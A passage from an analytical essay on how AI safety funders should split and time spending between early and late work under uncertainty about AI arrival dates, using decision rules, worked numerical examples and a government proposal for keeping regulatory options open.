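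- Expected value gives general work the whole budget if p is between 0.10 and 0.30, and nothing outside that range.
- Maximin gives it the whole budget, which guarantees 0.9.
- Minimax regret gives it a third and early work two-thirds. Late work gets nothing.

All three rules therefore recommend general work in some cases, but only maximin does so whatever the odds. Cotton-Barratt was wary of using a single strategy to handle both cases well and preferred a portfolio of separate efforts. At c = 0.7, the model also supports separate efforts.

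Early work can also have some value if AI comes late. Greenblatt argues that it transfers well, and that late work transfers less well. Suppose that, if AI comes late, each unit of early work yields a fraction t of what late work would have yielded. Early work is then the better choice when 3p is more than (1 − p)(1 − t). If t is one half, the chance of early arrival has to exceed about 14 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if nothing transfers. At Ord's 20 per cent, early work is better if t is above one quarter.

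Whether t is that high varies by project. A research community can turn to new problems, as Forethought notes, but detailed plans for controlling today's models would probably transfer much less. Multiplier points out that a master's degree is also somewhat flexible. The student loses the most urgent years if AI comes soon, but the degree is very useful for many later arrival dates, whereas research aimed at a distant future also depends on guessing what that future will be like.

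### Learning and keeping options open

Delaney also argues that someone who starts on early work can change plans after learning that AI is further off, while someone who starts on late work may have no time left after learning that AI is close. This can greatly change the best way to split a budget. Suppose returns follow the square-root example, p is 0.2, and the funder will receive the same sum again in five years if AI has not arrived. Late work then gets the rest of the first sum plus all of the second, so its payoff is √(2 − x). The best share of the first sum to spend on early work doubles from 36 to 72 per cent.

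The argument for postponing late work assumes that money spent on it will do as much good in five years as it does today. MacAskill and Taylor argue that some of this work can't wait without loss, and Delaney makes an exception for community-building because it can't be rushed at the end. If the benefits of late work grow by 10 per cent a year, a pound spent on it now is worth 1.6 pounds spent five years later, and the best share for early work falls to 42 per cent. At 25 per cent growth, that share falls to 21 per cent. The option to postpone late work is therefore a good reason to favour early work when the late work is research that builds on better AI systems, but a poor reason when it is training people.

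The funder could also hold money back until the date is clearer. With constant returns, money spent after the date is known yields 3 if AI is early and 1 if it is late, less whatever is lost by waiting. The option to wait is most valuable when the funder is closest to indifferent between the two kinds of work. At p = 1/4, where they tie, waiting beats both as long as the money keeps more than half its usefulness. The money must keep 57 per cent at p = 0.2 and 75 per cent at p = 0.5.

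However, warnings may not come, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way. If a warning arrives in only half the cases of early arrival, and the funder spends the money on late work when none comes, the figure for p = 0.2 rises from 57 to 73 per cent.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how fast AI safety donors should spend, comparing the best schedule with a low constant rate. With a median AGI date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule does at least 39 per cent better. With a median of 2050, the gain is 12 per cent. Plans that work across many possible worlds also involve faster spending, as do plans for a short timeline.

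*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models all donors as one and finds a lower best spending rate, at most 5 per cent a year even on an aggressive timeline. Its author says the model is wrong, though perhaps still right in the ways that matter. The models may not conflict in practice, since 5 per cent a year could still be faster than donors spend now. Center on Long-Term Risk calls weak modelling of other people's research a critical limitation, particularly for long timelines.

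Spending can produce information. If x-pox struck in two waves, treating half the first wave with each drug would show which one worked, and everyone in the second wave would receive that drug and live. Under Manski's adaptive minimax regret rule, the planner divides each new group using everything learned so far.

In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. It knows nothing about a new summer programme, which could produce any average from 0 to 4. The formula first assigns (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5 per cent of pupils to the programme. As the first group does better than expected each year, the range of possible averages narrows and the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent.

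An AI funder could learn in this way whether a young field grows or a safety technique works. But dividing money between early and late work gives no evidence about when AI will arrive, so the part of the decision that depends on p has to wait for other evidence.

Governments can keep options open too. Winter and Bullock propose a way to do this in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI. Bullock (2026) describes it as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if such systems appear. The essay rejects both leaving safety to the market and heavy precautionary restrictions. Its measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, channels for sharing information with allies, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Its main premise about timing is that this capacity takes so long to build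 that governments that wait for certainty will be too late.

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. That seems right for whistleblower protection and information sharing, but it is less clear for mandatory testing, which could delay releases. They also argue that the stakes justify almost anything that slightly improves the odds. Sunstein's objection to maximin, that budgets are limited, applies to this argument too.

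Their better argument is that optimists and pessimists should both want the capacity, even if they would use it differently. In the funder's terms, this is general work with a high c, and it belongs in the budget under any of the rules if c is high enough. Its value depends on someone using it. RAND advises against automatic triggers, so future officials would decide whether to act, and a government could train testers and then ignore their findings.
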